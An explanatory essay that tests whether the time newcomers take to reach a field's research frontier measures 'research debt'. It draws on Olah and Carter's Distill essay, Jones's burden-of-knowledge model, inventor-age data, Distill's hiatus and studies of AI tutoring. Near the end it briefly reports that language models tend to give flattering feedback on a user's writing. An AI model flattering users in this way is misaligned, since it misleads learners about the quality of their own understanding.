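# Time to the research frontier as a measure of research debt

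## What the essay "Research Debt" says

Research debt is the difficulty that builds up in a field when researchers publish ideas without explaining and refining them. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at Google Brain, an AI research group, set out the idea in *Research Debt*, a short essay dated 22 March 2017. Olah wrote most of it and Carter illustrated it. The essay appeared in Distill, "an interactive, visual journal for machine learning research" (Nielsen, 2017), whose launch Carter and Olah (2017) had announced two days earlier. Distill has since stopped publishing.

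Readers infer from the essay that the longer newcomers take to reach a field's research frontier, the more research debt the field has. The research frontier is the point at which a person knows enough about a field to add something new to it. Olah and Carter never state this measure, so how good the inference is depends on what they did write.

### The mountain

"Research Debt" opens by comparing learning a field to climbing a mountain. A newcomer has to take in a great deal of earlier work, learn techniques and build up intuition, and starts doing new work only at the top. The essay describes new results as stones thrown onto the summit, making the mountain slightly taller for the next person.

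Mathematics is the main example. People have been piling up stones there for centuries, and by now it is a whole range, with separate peaks built on particularly beautiful results. Nobody can climb all of them in a lifetime. (Two things are growing in this picture, the height of each peak and the number of peaks. Only the height bears on how long it takes to reach one frontier. The number bears on how much of mathematics one person will ever see.)

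Climbers tend to treat the labor as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter think this is a mistake, because people could build "paths and staircases" into the mountain, meaning outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks. Since the climb "could be massively easier", they see it as nothing to be proud of and call it "a mountain of debt", which gives the essay its title.

The essay's image of a mountain doesn't quite fit its claim that the climb is debt. The stones are results, so the mountain's height represents knowledge, and it would grow every year even if a field explained all its new results perfectly. Taken literally, then, "Research Debt" counts every new result as debt. Yet a few sentences earlier it says that the difficulty of the climb reflects tremendous progress, though that line could be either the essay's own view or a report of what people tell themselves.

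A more charitable reading is that the stones are knowledge, the missing staircases are debt, and both add to the time to the frontier. The necessary time is what would remain under the best possible explanations, and the rest is avoidable. Olah and Carter do not draw this line themselves, and it would be blurry, because they also hold that a good explanation often transforms the idea it explains. If so, better explanations can also reduce some of what there is to learn.

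Keer (2017), an early reader who had finished a physics thesis and wanted to leave academia, responded to the essay in *Research debt, double distilled*. She was sad that nobody can range over the whole of mathematics any more, as Henri Poincaré supposedly could, and thought this loss was probably unavoidable. But she also thought that a lot of "compression" was within reach, and that better explanations would be very easy to achieve once somebody put resources into them. The loss she accepted concerns how many fields one person can learn. She did not estimate how much of the work of reaching the frontier of any single field is necessary.

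### Four kinds of debt

The word "debt" comes from programming, where programmers take on technical debt by writing software in a way that is quick now but causes trouble later. Keer describes it as the awkward stuff that people push aside to get a program into production. Someone eventually has to deal with it, and it tends to compound. Bad variable names and missing documentation are typical examples. The program runs, but the next person to work on it loses days. Olah and Carter mention a parallel from management, institutional debt, which an organization takes on when it grows quickly and lets bad practices creep in.

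A researcher can take on debt in the same way, by publishing a result quickly without explaining it, so that every reader has to spend extra hours understanding it. The analogy leaves out that researchers have less reason to clean up than software teams, which often have to work with their own bad code. A researcher who writes an unclear paper already understands it, so the extra work falls on other people.

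"Research Debt" accepts that a young idea will naturally be rough for a while, like an early prototype in engineering, so it doesn't object to taking on debt in itself. It criticizes how often researchers stop at that stage, publish the rough version and move on.

"Research Debt" lists four forms of research debt. The most obvious is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation anywhere and each reader has to struggle with it alone. The essay has no worked example, but Keer gives one from undergraduate mathematics. She writes that linear algebra and complex analysis are visual subjects, but courses often rush through them, and students come away with a fragile understanding based on rote calculation.

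Most ideas start out rough and become far easier to understand once people find the right analogies, language and ways of thinking. Until then the ideas are undigested, and even a careful writer can explain only the rough version. Keer's interest in more advanced mathematics provides an example here too. She thinks teachers could introduce much of it earlier if someone had digested it better, and she points to a short book on differential forms (roughly, the things one integrates over curves and surfaces) for second-year engineering students.

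A field ends up with bad abstractions and notation when it gets stuck with its first formalism. Olah and Carter give two examples. The first is that an object with extra electrons counts as negatively charged. Physicists settled the sign convention before anyone knew about electrons, so students have to learn that current runs one way while the electrons run the other. The second is that "pi is wrong". Mathematicians define a circle by its radius, but π is the ratio of the circumference to the diameter, so a full turn is 2π and a quarter turn is π/2. With a constant τ = 2π, a quarter turn would be τ/4. Using π doesn't cause anyone to get a theorem wrong, but it makes learning slightly harder for everyone.

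Noise is the last form of research debt the essay describes. There are countless papers and no easy way to filter or summarize them. Researchers may have to struggle through each paper just to get one sentence on what it found. "Research Debt" partly blames incentives that reward being prolific. Its view is that noise is the main way experts experience research debt. This is awkward for a measure based on how long newcomers take to reach the frontier, because it misses the time that someone who arrived ten years ago still loses to noise every week.

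### Interpretive labor

"Research Debt" builds on a borrowed concept, interpretive labor, which is the effort of getting an idea across. An explainer can do nearly all of this work or leave readers to struggle with it. When there are many readers, leaving it to them takes a lot of effort in total, since each has to do it separately (the essay gives a small formula for this). The essay defines research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor".

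The phrase "interpretive labor" originally had a harsher meaning. The anthropologist David Graeber used it in a 2006 lecture, which he later revised and published as *Dead zones of the imagination* (Graeber, 2012). He describes it as the constant work of imagining how things look from someone else's point of view, and argues that power determines who has to do it. People who can fall back on force have little need to understand those beneath them, while those beneath study the powerful closely. He gives the example of American situation comedies of the 1950s, which had stock jokes about the impossibility of understanding women, though the women in them never seemed to have trouble understanding men. Women had no income of their own, so they'd had little choice but to learn. Graeber had felt something similar while trying to get power of attorney for his mother after her strokes. He put so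 much energy into reading the moods of bank officials and a notary that he printed his name on the signature line.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), wrote a post called "Interpretive Labor" in 2015. On a page of her blog from that August, *EA Book Roundup*, she recalled imagining that the post would help people in their relationships. Olah and Carter cite it alongside Graeber's book *The Utopia of Rules* and thank her for comments. The term had lost most of its political meaning by the time it reached them. In their version, readers do the work because there are many of them and researchers gain little by doing it for them, not because anyone threatens them. Still, a first-year student deciphering a famous professor's paper is perhaps in a similar position to Graeber at the bank.

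"Research Debt" also counts as debt the ideas that nobody has digested, or that nobody has digested in public, along with those that people explain badly. It says that some people hold a much more developed version of an idea than anything they have shared, often because the better version doesn't suit traditional publication. If that is right, two students can enter the same field, with the same debt, and need very different amounts of time to reach the frontier, because one of them works near someone who can explain the better version.

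### What the essay supports about time

*Research Debt* gives no unit of debt, no formula for learning time and no data on how long newcomers take in any field. Its only calculation in hours adds up the seconds that a better blog post could save readers.

The effect of debt that "Research Debt" discusses most is fragmentation. As a field grows, keeping up with everyone else's work becomes too much effort, so researchers specialize to cope. It then gets harder for them to build on each other's results, and the field fragments. This may make time to the frontier a less reliable measure of debt, because a narrower topic usually requires less background and a specialist can reach its frontier sooner. A field with a lot of debt could in principle be split into many narrow topics, each with a short time to the frontier.

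The text does support a claim that runs in the other direction. Better explanations would make the climb much easier, and an easier climb is presumably a shorter one, although "easier" is the word the authors use. They do not suggest that the climb could vanish. So if a field paid off its debt, its time to the frontier should fall. To argue backwards, from a long climb to a large debt, a reader has to assume something more: either that fields need about the same necessary time, or that one can estimate the necessary time and subtract it. Mathematics might have a longer climb than machine learning because mathematicians explain themselves worse, or because there is more mathematics. The essay provides no way to tell. (The economist Benjamin Jones calls the second possibility the burden of knowledge.)

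Olah and Carter write that research debt is insidious because it's normal. People are used to mediocre explanations and assume that no one could do better. This suggests that people inside a field would be poor judges of how much of their training was necessary, and would probably say that nearly all of it was.

### Olah's restatement in 2021

Olah returned to the comparison with climbing a mountain four years later, this time mentioning years, in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. He said that in mathematics a person will probably spend "years and years" climbing through earlier ideas before doing research. He thought the length of the climb was "often a reflection" of too little work on explanations and on good infrastructure for learning, although people take pride in it because it seems to show that the subject is profound.

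"Often" is weaker than the unqualified claim of 2017, and it allows that some climbs to the frontier are long for good reasons. Olah also said that the problem was getting worse over time, since results pile up and the occasional beautiful textbook only helps a little, and that it tends to be worse in older fields. This is as close as he comes to ranking fields by their debt, and he ranks them by age rather than by how long their students take. Older fields have also had more time to accumulate knowledge, so a long climb in one could still be due to either research debt or the amount there is to learn.

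The ages came from the host, Rob Wiblin, who said that in many fields people can't contribute until they are 30, with a PhD and a good deal more behind them, and in some perhaps not until 35 or 40. He first attributed this to the size of the knowledge base rather than to research debt, and he suspected that some fields were nearing the limits of the human brain. He then added that ideas get messier towards the frontier because no textbook covers the newest results. Olah neither endorsed nor disputed the ages. He replied that researchers often have less incentive to work on exposition near the frontier.

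Anyone who read only the written summary of the episode could fairly conclude that Olah had offered the age of new researchers as a sign of research debt, though he did not do so in the conversation itself. The 80,000 Hours summary says it can take someone "until their 30s or later to earn their stripes", in a paragraph that opens by crediting the explanation to Olah. The next paragraph gives his view that researchers are nowhere near communicating existing knowledge as well as they could.

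Olah offered an extreme case that time to the frontier measures badly. He recalled an article by the mathematician William Thurston, which he described as being about killing a field. Someone takes all the easy results, explains almost none of them and leaves. Newcomers get no credit for redoing those results, and they can't build on results they can't follow. Such a field has about as much research debt as a field can have, but hardly anyone spends extra years learning it. Most people would go elsewhere, and the measure leaves them out because they never reach the frontier.

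## Whether a long time to the frontier shows a large debt

The argument from a long climb to a large debt is short enough to write out:

- Newcomers have to absorb earlier work before they can add to it.
- Poor explanation makes absorbing that work take longer.
- So the longer newcomers take in a field, the more research debt the field has.

Both premises are plausible, and *Research Debt* supports them. But they imply only that reaching a field's frontier takes longer with bad explanations than it would with good ones. The conclusion compares different fields, or one field at two dates, so it also needs the assumption that their necessary times are about equal.

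### Necessary and avoidable time

Only avoidable time is debt, so ranking fields by their total time can put them in the wrong order.

Take two invented fields. Newcomers to field A need five years, of which four and a half are necessary. Newcomers to field B need two years, of which half a year is necessary. By total time, A looks much worse. But A wastes half a year of each newcomer's life and B wastes a year and a half, which is three quarters of the training. By debt per newcomer, B is worse. (The number of newcomers could reverse this again. If A takes in a hundred people a year and B takes in twenty, A loses fifty person-years annually and B loses thirty. Olah and Carter add up effort over all readers, so they might prefer the version with the headcount.)

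In a real field, nobody knows the necessary time, stipulated above as four and a half years for field A. Measuring it would require timing students who learn from the best possible explanation of the field, which doesn't exist. But people can sometimes observe the effect of a better explanation than the last one. Suppose someone writes a new textbook for field A, and newcomers who use it learn to do the same things in four years. Then the necessary time is at most four years, not four and a half, and at least one of the original five years was avoidable. The new textbook doesn't set a lower limit, because the next one might reduce the time to three years.

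The time people take to reach the frontier with a better explanation is an upper bound on the necessary time, and the time the explanation saves them is a lower bound on the avoidable time. Where nobody has tried to explain a field better, the only upper bound on the necessary time is the time people currently take. Unfortunately, these are the fields where one would most suspect a large debt.

Necessary time can also fall without anyone explaining anything better. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of astronomy before Copernicus, when improving the Earth-centered model meant mastering centuries of measurements and loops upon loops. The post argues that most of this became unnecessary once astronomers put the sun at the center. A commenter replied that this case is extreme, that students still start with Newton although Einstein superseded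 him, and that whoever builds a new theory has to know the old one well enough to show why the new one is better. That seems right, but people who enter the field later may still have much less to learn.

### Jones's model of the climb

Jones, the economist who writes of a burden of knowledge, worked out what people would do if the frontier became harder to reach. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, a working paper that the Review of Economic Studies published in 2009, pictures knowledge as a circle, with electronics on one stretch, say, and biochemistry on another. Before she can invent anything, an innovator has to choose a place on the circle and a breadth of expertise, b. The depth of knowledge, D, is how much there is to know at each point. She therefore learns an amount bD, and her education costs

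E = (bD)^ε

where ε is positive, so learning more costs more. (In the main model E is a one-off cost. An appendix adds training time, which also rises with bD, and the results below carry over.)

In the model, an innovator's income rises with the breadth of her expertise, b, raised to a power β, because someone who knows more has more to build on. She broadens her expertise until learning a little more would cost as much as it brings in. With these formulas, she ends up spending a fraction β/ε of her lifetime earnings from innovation on education, regardless of how deep her field is.

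An innovator's earnings don't depend on the depth of her field either. If drug research paid better than furniture design, people would move into drug research and duplicate each other's ideas until the advantage was gone. So everyone who starts at the same time expects the same earnings, spends the same fraction on education and learns the same amount. That amount is bD, the fraction of the field an innovator masters times the field's depth, so b must be smaller where D is larger. In a field with a depth of 100, innovators who each master a fifth of it learn 20 units. In a field with a depth of 200, they master a tenth and also learn 20 units. Both groups train for the same length of time, but those in the deeper field need more teammates.

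Jones's D is the amount of knowledge, and he has no separate term for how badly people have explained it. Let r be the factor by which poor explanations multiply the work of learning, with r = 1 for the best possible explanations, so that E = (rbD)^ε. By the same reasoning, rbD is now equal across fields. Two fields of the same depth, one with r = 1 and the other with r = 2, would have equally long training, but researchers in the badly explained field would master half as much of it. The debt would make researchers narrower without making their training longer.

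This fits the essay's remark that people specialize "as a defense mechanism", although Jones was thinking of students deciding what to learn rather than of working researchers.

Jones also shows why education can lengthen even if the distance to the frontier, D, stays the same. As the economy grows, a successful invention earns more, and innovators spend the same fraction of a larger income on education. This happens even if D falls, which Jones allows for because new ideas can replace or simplify old ones. He writes D = X^δ, where X is the economy's productivity, and finds that people become more specialized over time only if δ is greater than 1/ε, which means that knowledge deepens quickly relative to how easily people can learn it. His evidence for a growing burden is therefore that people are both studying longer and specializing more. If they were specializing more while D stayed the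 same, they should need less education.

The result that training is equally long in every field depends on the assumption that people can specialize as narrowly as they like. This may be reasonable for inventors, but it is less obviously true in mathematics, where even a very narrow problem can require several years of general background. In such a field, extra depth or bad explanation would still add some years to training.

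### Ages at first patent

Jones tested the model with US patents. Patent records contain no birth dates, so he ran inventors' names and zip codes through a public website, which returned a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 people. The sample is not random, because a patent listed a zip code only if the inventor had not yet assigned the rights to anyone. Everyone in the sample had therefore probably worked independently at least once. Jones found that controlling for this had little effect on the age results.

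To measure the trend over time, he kept only the 6,541 people who first appeared in the records in 1985 or later, at ages 25 to 35. Their average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years a decade. Meanwhile, inventors working alone became about 6% less likely each decade to switch fields between patents, and US teams grew by about 17% a decade.

Comparing fields matters more here, because people want a measure of debt partly to rank fields. In 30 of 36 technology categories, the mean age at first patent was between 29.0 and 29.9. It was 29.7 for nuclear and X-ray technology and 29.1 for furniture and house fixtures. Average team size varied far more, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. Jones predicted this pattern.

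The similar ages are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the comparison includes only people who first patented between 23 and 33. Every average had to fall within that range, and anyone who needed until 38 was left out. This can hide a large difference between fields. If the ages in two fields followed bell curves centered on 33 and 38, each with a standard deviation of eight years, the averages within the window would be about 28.6 and 29.2, so a gap of five years would appear as a gap of about seven months.

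Jones reports that a window from 25 to 35 gives similar results with even less variation, but that window is just as narrow. Moving the window up two years also raised the overall average from 29.3 to 31.0, which suggests that the window largely determines the averages. The data are compatible with both equally long training in every field and differences of several years between fields.

In another test, Jones used the chain of earlier patents behind each patent as a rough measure of the knowledge it built on. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a first patent at most 0.1 years later. But the ages came from similarly narrow windows. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, have since built a much larger database. It has estimated ages for 1.5 million inventors, according to New Things Under the Sun, a newsletter about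 research on innovation. The database should allow a comparison with wider windows.

### Other reasons for a late start

Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, found that the average age at which mathematicians first published in a top journal rose significantly. They followed 48,851 researchers who had published in ten such journals over 64 years, and added birth years from public sources. Single-author papers also began to cite more references, and the number of authors per paper grew.

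Longer reference lists suggest that there is more to know, although citation habits also change. The ages are harder to interpret. A mathematician's first paper in a top journal may come years after their first new result, and competition for space in those journals may have grown. If journals take two years longer to publish a paper, its author is two years older when it appears, however quickly they learned the field. Brendel and Schweitzer's bibliography includes a 2002 article by Ellison on the slowdown of publishing in economics.

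Funding is another cause of delay. The average age at which researchers received their first R01, a major research grant from the US National Institutes of Health, rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 43 in 2016, according to the blog Nintil. That is about two years a decade, three times the rise that Jones found among inventors. People who win these grants have usually been publishing for years, so much of the wait probably comes after they reach the frontier. *Against the burden of knowledge* argues that decaying institutions explain the aging of researchers just as well as accumulating knowledge does. The causes it cites are cautious funders, inward-looking networks of reviewers and hurdles that multiply with the number of applicants. A biologist who waits three years for a grant adds three years to these statistics, but those years are neither necessary time nor research debt.

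Teamwork can make the time to the frontier look shorter than it is. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) reports that recent cohorts of early-career researchers show no robust increase in output after adjusting for collaboration. They appear on more papers largely because each paper has more authors. A student may therefore get a first paper by doing one part of somebody else's project, well before they could have come up with it themselves.

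Some newer studies look at the average age of everyone who publishes or patents, which is even less informative about newcomers. Hamermesh (2025), in *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing*, found that the average age of authors in three leading economics journals had risen almost steadily since the 1960s. That could happen simply because older economists keep publishing. Jung and Ejermo (2014), in *Demographic patterns and trends in patenting*, were surprised to find that the average age of inventors in Sweden had instead fallen in all areas of technology, even though inventors had become more educated. Their suggested explanations include new technological opportunities and a greater general readiness to patent. Either could bring in many young inventors at once and lower the average, even if each of them had taken longer to train.

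### When newcomers stay away

All these studies count only people who eventually published, patented or won a grant. Olah's extreme case, a field that newcomers avoid, comes from Thurston's experience. Thurston describes it in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1993 essay that Olah and Carter cite. As a graduate student in the early 1970s, he began proving major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations.

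Thurston published his most important theorems, but his papers relied on background that this young field had never standardized, and he didn't spend much time explaining it. They also included cryptic remarks, such as that a certain invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation, which mystified most readers. He thought this had created a "high entry barrier". He also blamed the system of credit, because mathematicians wanted to understand things for themselves and have theorems of their own, and he had been giving them answers. He didn't think the field had run out of interesting questions.

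Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, put more weight on the theorems. They write that Thurston solved all the major open problems on foliations within four or five years, and that this eventually led to the disappearance of the foliation group at Orsay, near Paris. If people left because the best problems were gone, research debt had less to do with it. But Laudenbach and Papadopoulos also describe unexpected recent results by G. Meigniez, who returned to Thurston's ideas. These results support Thurston's view that there was more to find, although they came decades later and don't show that a student in 1976 could have found them.

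A badly explained field can look quick to learn if it deters the students who would take longest. Suppose ten students consider such a field. Nine hear that reaching the frontier will take them eight years, and they choose something else. The tenth has an office next to the leading expert and gets there in three, so the recorded time is three years. If the explanations get worse and deter more of the slower learners, the recorded time may even fall, and if nobody enters the field, there is no time to record.

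Thurston did things differently when he turned to three-dimensional spaces and their geometry. He wrote notes for a graduate course and ended up mailing them to about 1,200 people. He concentrated on the shared background, and was slow to publish proofs, which left room for others to get credit. Readers told him that the notes were beautiful, but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. A seminar at Orsay on his related work on surfaces got stuck on one problem and, as Laudenbach and Papadopoulos recount, found the complete answer only when Thurston joined a later session in 1978. A survey of learning time would have recorded all this effort in a subject that people were flocking to, and very little in the one they had abandoned. (Thurston had changed both how he explained things and how much credit he left for others, so the contrast can't show which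 of the two kept people in the field.)

Jones thought that accumulating knowledge would probably hold back economic growth, but that this could be avoided, for example if a scientific revolution simplified what people have to learn. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, modeled AI that condenses existing knowledge for people. In their model, this reduces the burden of learning but can also filter out information that later proves valuable.

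Jones also thought that more efficient teaching could outweigh the growth of knowledge, though he expected human physiology to set some limit. By the logic of his model, however, students who could learn faster would learn more and still train for about as long. A field could then clear much of its research debt and produce researchers with broader knowledge, while its time to the frontier hardly changed.

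## Distillation as the remedy, and what happened to Distill

Olah and Carter's remedy for research debt is distillation, which involves more than tidying up the prose of a finished result. According to *Research Debt*, a good explanation often transforms the idea, and this can take as much work and insight as discovering it did.

Olah and Carter argue that people think with notations, abstractions and diagrams as well as reading them, and call these "user interfaces for ideas". A researcher who finds a better one can think more clearly about the idea. A researcher who can't explain an idea well often hasn't fully understood it. If that is right, a field can't leave its explaining to writers who know the subject less well, or to a single textbook author, who would have to rework every idea from scratch.

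Gabriel Goh's Distill article on momentum, a method for speeding up optimization, is a good example of explanation producing some new understanding. Goh analyzed the problem through its eigenvalues (roughly, how sharply a function curves in different directions) and built an interactive diagram. Distill (2018), an update from the journal's editors, recounts that building the diagram exposed gaps in Goh's thinking, because momentum flattened the eigenvalues in surprising ways. One case can't show that distillation usually takes as much skill as discovery, though, and the essay doesn't compare the hours each takes.

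Expertise can also make it harder to explain an idea. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah described experts who hear that their explanation is hard to follow, add more detail, and make it worse. He suspected they forget that, unlike their readers, they already know why the idea is worth the effort and have memorized the terms, which therefore don't strain their working memory. A distiller therefore needs an expert's understanding and some sense of what it is like to lack it.

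### The cost of explaining and the cost of understanding

The essay's case for spending so much effort rests on a small formula. Suppose N researchers all want to follow each other's work. Each spends a hours explaining their own work and b hours understanding the work of each of the other N − 1 people. Each person then spends

a + b(N − 1)

hours. (The essay writes this more loosely as O(a + bN), which grows in the same way.) For the whole group, the time spent explaining is aN, while the time spent understanding is bN(N − 1), which grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

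Take an invented group whose members explain their work quickly, with a = 10 and b = 2. They could instead explain it carefully, with a = 30 and b = 1. The two policies cost the same when

10 + 2(N − 1) = 30 + (N − 1)

which gives N = 21, with everyone spending 50 hours. In a group of five, quick explanations are cheaper, at 18 hours each against 34. In a group of 101, careful explanations are much cheaper, at 130 hours against 210.

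The formula also gives the largest size a field can reach before people stop following all of it. If each person can spare 100 hours, quick explanations support a group of 46 and careful ones a group of 71. These figures quantify the essay's argument about fragmentation, but the advantage of careful explanations depends on people having enough time. With only 40 hours each, quick explanations support 16 people and careful ones 11.

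A careful explanation saves time for its readers but not for its writer. In the group of 101, everyone would save 80 hours if they all switched, but a researcher who switched alone would lose 20 hours while the other hundred gained one hour each. This fits the essay's remark that good researchers mostly neglect distillation because it isn't worth their while to divert energy from getting results.

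Newcomers strengthen the case for careful explanation. Someone who has to absorb a hundred pieces of work needs 200 hours with the quick explanations and 100 with the careful ones, and the authors have already done the extra writing. Each careful explanation takes its author 20 more hours and saves each reader one, so 20 readers make up for the extra time. Those readers can include students who arrive ten years later.

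Even tiny improvements to an explanation are worthwhile when many people read it. Olah and Carter note that over 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each reader one second saves about 30 hours in total. In 2021 Olah added that the number of readers depends on quality, because the best explanation becomes the one everybody reads.

Most research papers have no such audience. The journal's editors later wrote, in Distill (2021), that for every paper where the public badly needs protection from misinformation, thousands interest only a handful of researchers. If a paper has five readers, spending 20 extra hours on explanation saves them an hour each, or five hours in total. By this arithmetic, distillation saves the most time on ideas that everyone in a field has to learn, and for some of the newest results it may take more time than it saves. A newcomer meets those results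 last, just below the frontier, so some of the avoidable time there might not be worth removing.

### What Distill tried

In their 2017 essay, Olah and Carter wrote that plenty of people wanted to distill research but had no career path, no place to learn and few role models. They thought the underlying problem was that other researchers didn't count distillation as a real contribution. Distill was meant to help by publishing explanations and interactive articles in a form that universities would credit. Carter and Olah launched it in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others, and it offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas.

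By August 2018 the journal had published only 12 papers, but they had drawn more than a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations each. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of indexed journals, but acknowledged that the comparison favored a journal with so few papers. These figures show that people read and used the articles, but they don't measure whether anyone learned faster.

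The editors were already struggling. Most authors lacked the design skills that Distill required, so the editors, all volunteers with research jobs, spent 20 to 80 hours helping with each article. They also had to decide whether to accept the articles they had been helping to write.

On 2 July 2021 they announced a hiatus of one year, which has since become indefinite. The Distill statement gives up two beliefs behind the journal:

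- The editors no longer thought that publication in a journal would win this work much academic credit. Open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones remained unmoved.
- They no longer thought that the lack of a venue was the main bottleneck. They now blamed the amount of effort an article took and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills it required.

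Several Distill volunteers burned out. Some early articles had taken more than 50 hours of editorial help, which the editors compared to writing a short article of their own. Their advice often came too late, because the author had already settled the article's foundations. Some critics thought it corrupt that the editors published in their own journal, although few other people were doing this kind of work.

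Olah's own view changed in the same way. He told 80,000 Hours that "a lot of parts of the thesis were wrong". He said that people who write excellent explanations do it because they feel strongly driven to, and that others don't because it is hard. Even if a university counted a tutorial the same as a normal paper, the tutorial might take five times as much effort.

That last point makes Olah's change of mind smaller than it first appears. If a tutorial takes five times the work and earns the same credit, the reward is still too low for the work involved. Olah gave up the hope that a journal could raise the reward enough. *Research Debt* had already said that distillation could be as hard as discovery, which was a reason to expect that equal credit might not be enough. It had also called for reliable jobs in distillation, but volunteers ran the journal, so it never tested that proposal.

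The editors thought that most such articles should now appear on their authors' own websites. Olah began in roughly this way, on a personal blog. When he left it for Distill, Olah (2017) reported that people had read the blog's articles more than two million times and that university courses used some of them.

In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) looks for ways to reduce the effort distillation takes. She observes that each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer, and she proposes reusable diagrams that authors could embed in their own papers, contributions from readers, and grants for distillation. Reusable diagrams would reduce the design work, but they wouldn't do much for an idea that still needs a better abstraction. Contributions from readers may also be scarce. Oderinwale notes that most papers on one site for commenting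 on research have no comments.

### Whether better explanation speeds up learning

The remedy depends on people learning faster when they get better explanations. Most of the recent experiments on this test AI tutors, and they usually give people a fixed amount of time and measure what they learn.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such experiments. It gave 2,383 people practice questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about as well as the AI tutors.

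Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also tested what people remembered. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test immediately afterwards, students who were allowed to use AI for this scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher. Neither group could use AI on the tests. The gains lasted among students who had mainly asked for explanations and faded among those who had the AI write for them. This comparison is weak because students chose how to use the AI and, judging by the study's percentages, the second group probably had fewer than ten people.

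*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Harvard in which college students learned significantly more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in a class. However, class length is fixed, so students who understand the material early can't leave. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the researchers recommended using the tutor to introduce difficult material and leaving class time for advanced problem-solving.

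Saving time on a task can be different from saving time on learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI spent 5.9 minutes on one programming task, while those who didn't spent 11.4. But the students without AI did better on quizzes about the material. Two days later, 65% of them could accurately recall a line of code from their own submission, compared with 45% of those who had used AI. Judging by time alone, AI would seem to have nearly halved the work of learning.

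Clearer text alone seems to help a little. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a team at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts, some of them biomedical papers, or versions simplified by a language model. Readers of the simplified versions answered questions roughly 4% more accurately. The model was meant to keep as much of the content as possible, so the study tests clearer wording more than distillation.

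*Connecting the Dots* (2026) comes closest to research-level material. In it, 18 undergraduates had 25 minutes to read a real computer science paper and answer ten questions, with the paper still in front of them. Half used an interface in which AI had linked the figures to the passages that explained them. These students gave better answers, but their times did not differ significantly from the others'. One question depended on a detail 62 paragraphs away, in an appendix, and only one student got full marks for it. The task is a small version of what the essay calls struggling with a paper, but the students only had to look things up, not do anything new with what they found.

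These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and none followed anyone to a research frontier. We can't simply extrapolate from a gain of 6 points in an hour to years saved in a PhD. Even if the gains did add up, students who learn faster might learn more instead of finishing earlier, as Jones's model implies.

### Language models as explainers

Language models change the formula more than Distill could. Before them, lowering b usually required an author to raise a. Now a reader can ask a model about a confusing paragraph without taking any of the author's time. If this brings b down from 2 hours to 1 in the invented group while a stays at 10, everyone gains, however small the group is. The reader who makes the effort also gets the benefit, so it no longer matters much that authors have little reason to explain. The cheapest tutor in *StudentBench* cost about seven cents per session.

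Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in 2025 that anyone entering a field without using language models was "making a mistake". He thought they were particularly good at lowering barriers to entry, but that people used them too passively, by asking for a summary of a paper, which leaves them unable to tell whether they have understood it. *TreeReader* (2025) found that five of six graduate researchers interviewed were using language models to produce summaries. Nanda advised newcomers to ask for exercises, or to summarize the paper in their own words and have the model find the errors. Because models tend to give flattering feedback, he suggested telling them that somebody else wrote the text and wants brutal criticism.

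When a model explains an idea privately to one reader, the public version of the idea stays the same. If a hundred people ask a model about the same obscure paper, they get a hundred explanations, each person has to judge whether theirs is right, and the next reader starts again from the obscure paper. Even an excellent AI tutor can explain why electrons count as negative, but it can't change the convention. It also can't pass on a better version of an idea that an expert has worked out but never shared.

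Models can also help authors. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), experts found extracts from papers clearer and more exciting after a language model had improved them. A model might also go beyond this easy polishing and help with distillation in the full sense, by finding better notation or the right analogy. But the field would benefit only once somebody published the result and other people adopted it.

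### Whether difficulty trains judgment

Some of the difficulty may be worth keeping. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) discusses researchers who direct AI agents to do much of the execution. It argues that research skill comes from friction. A PhD student who spends weeks rebuilding someone else's method learns what can go wrong in the code, and one who writes a literature review from scratch learns to tell important papers from minor ones. Students who delegate this work from the start may never develop the taste to choose good problems or the knowledge to catch an agent's mistakes, which makes them depend on the agents even more.

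If Feng and Liu are right, some of the hours that AI could remove are part of the necessary time. But their examples are mostly about doing the work, while distillation makes the ideas behind it easier to understand. A student with a perfect explanation of a method can still spend weeks building it. Decoding bad notation seems less useful, except perhaps as practice for reading other badly written papers.

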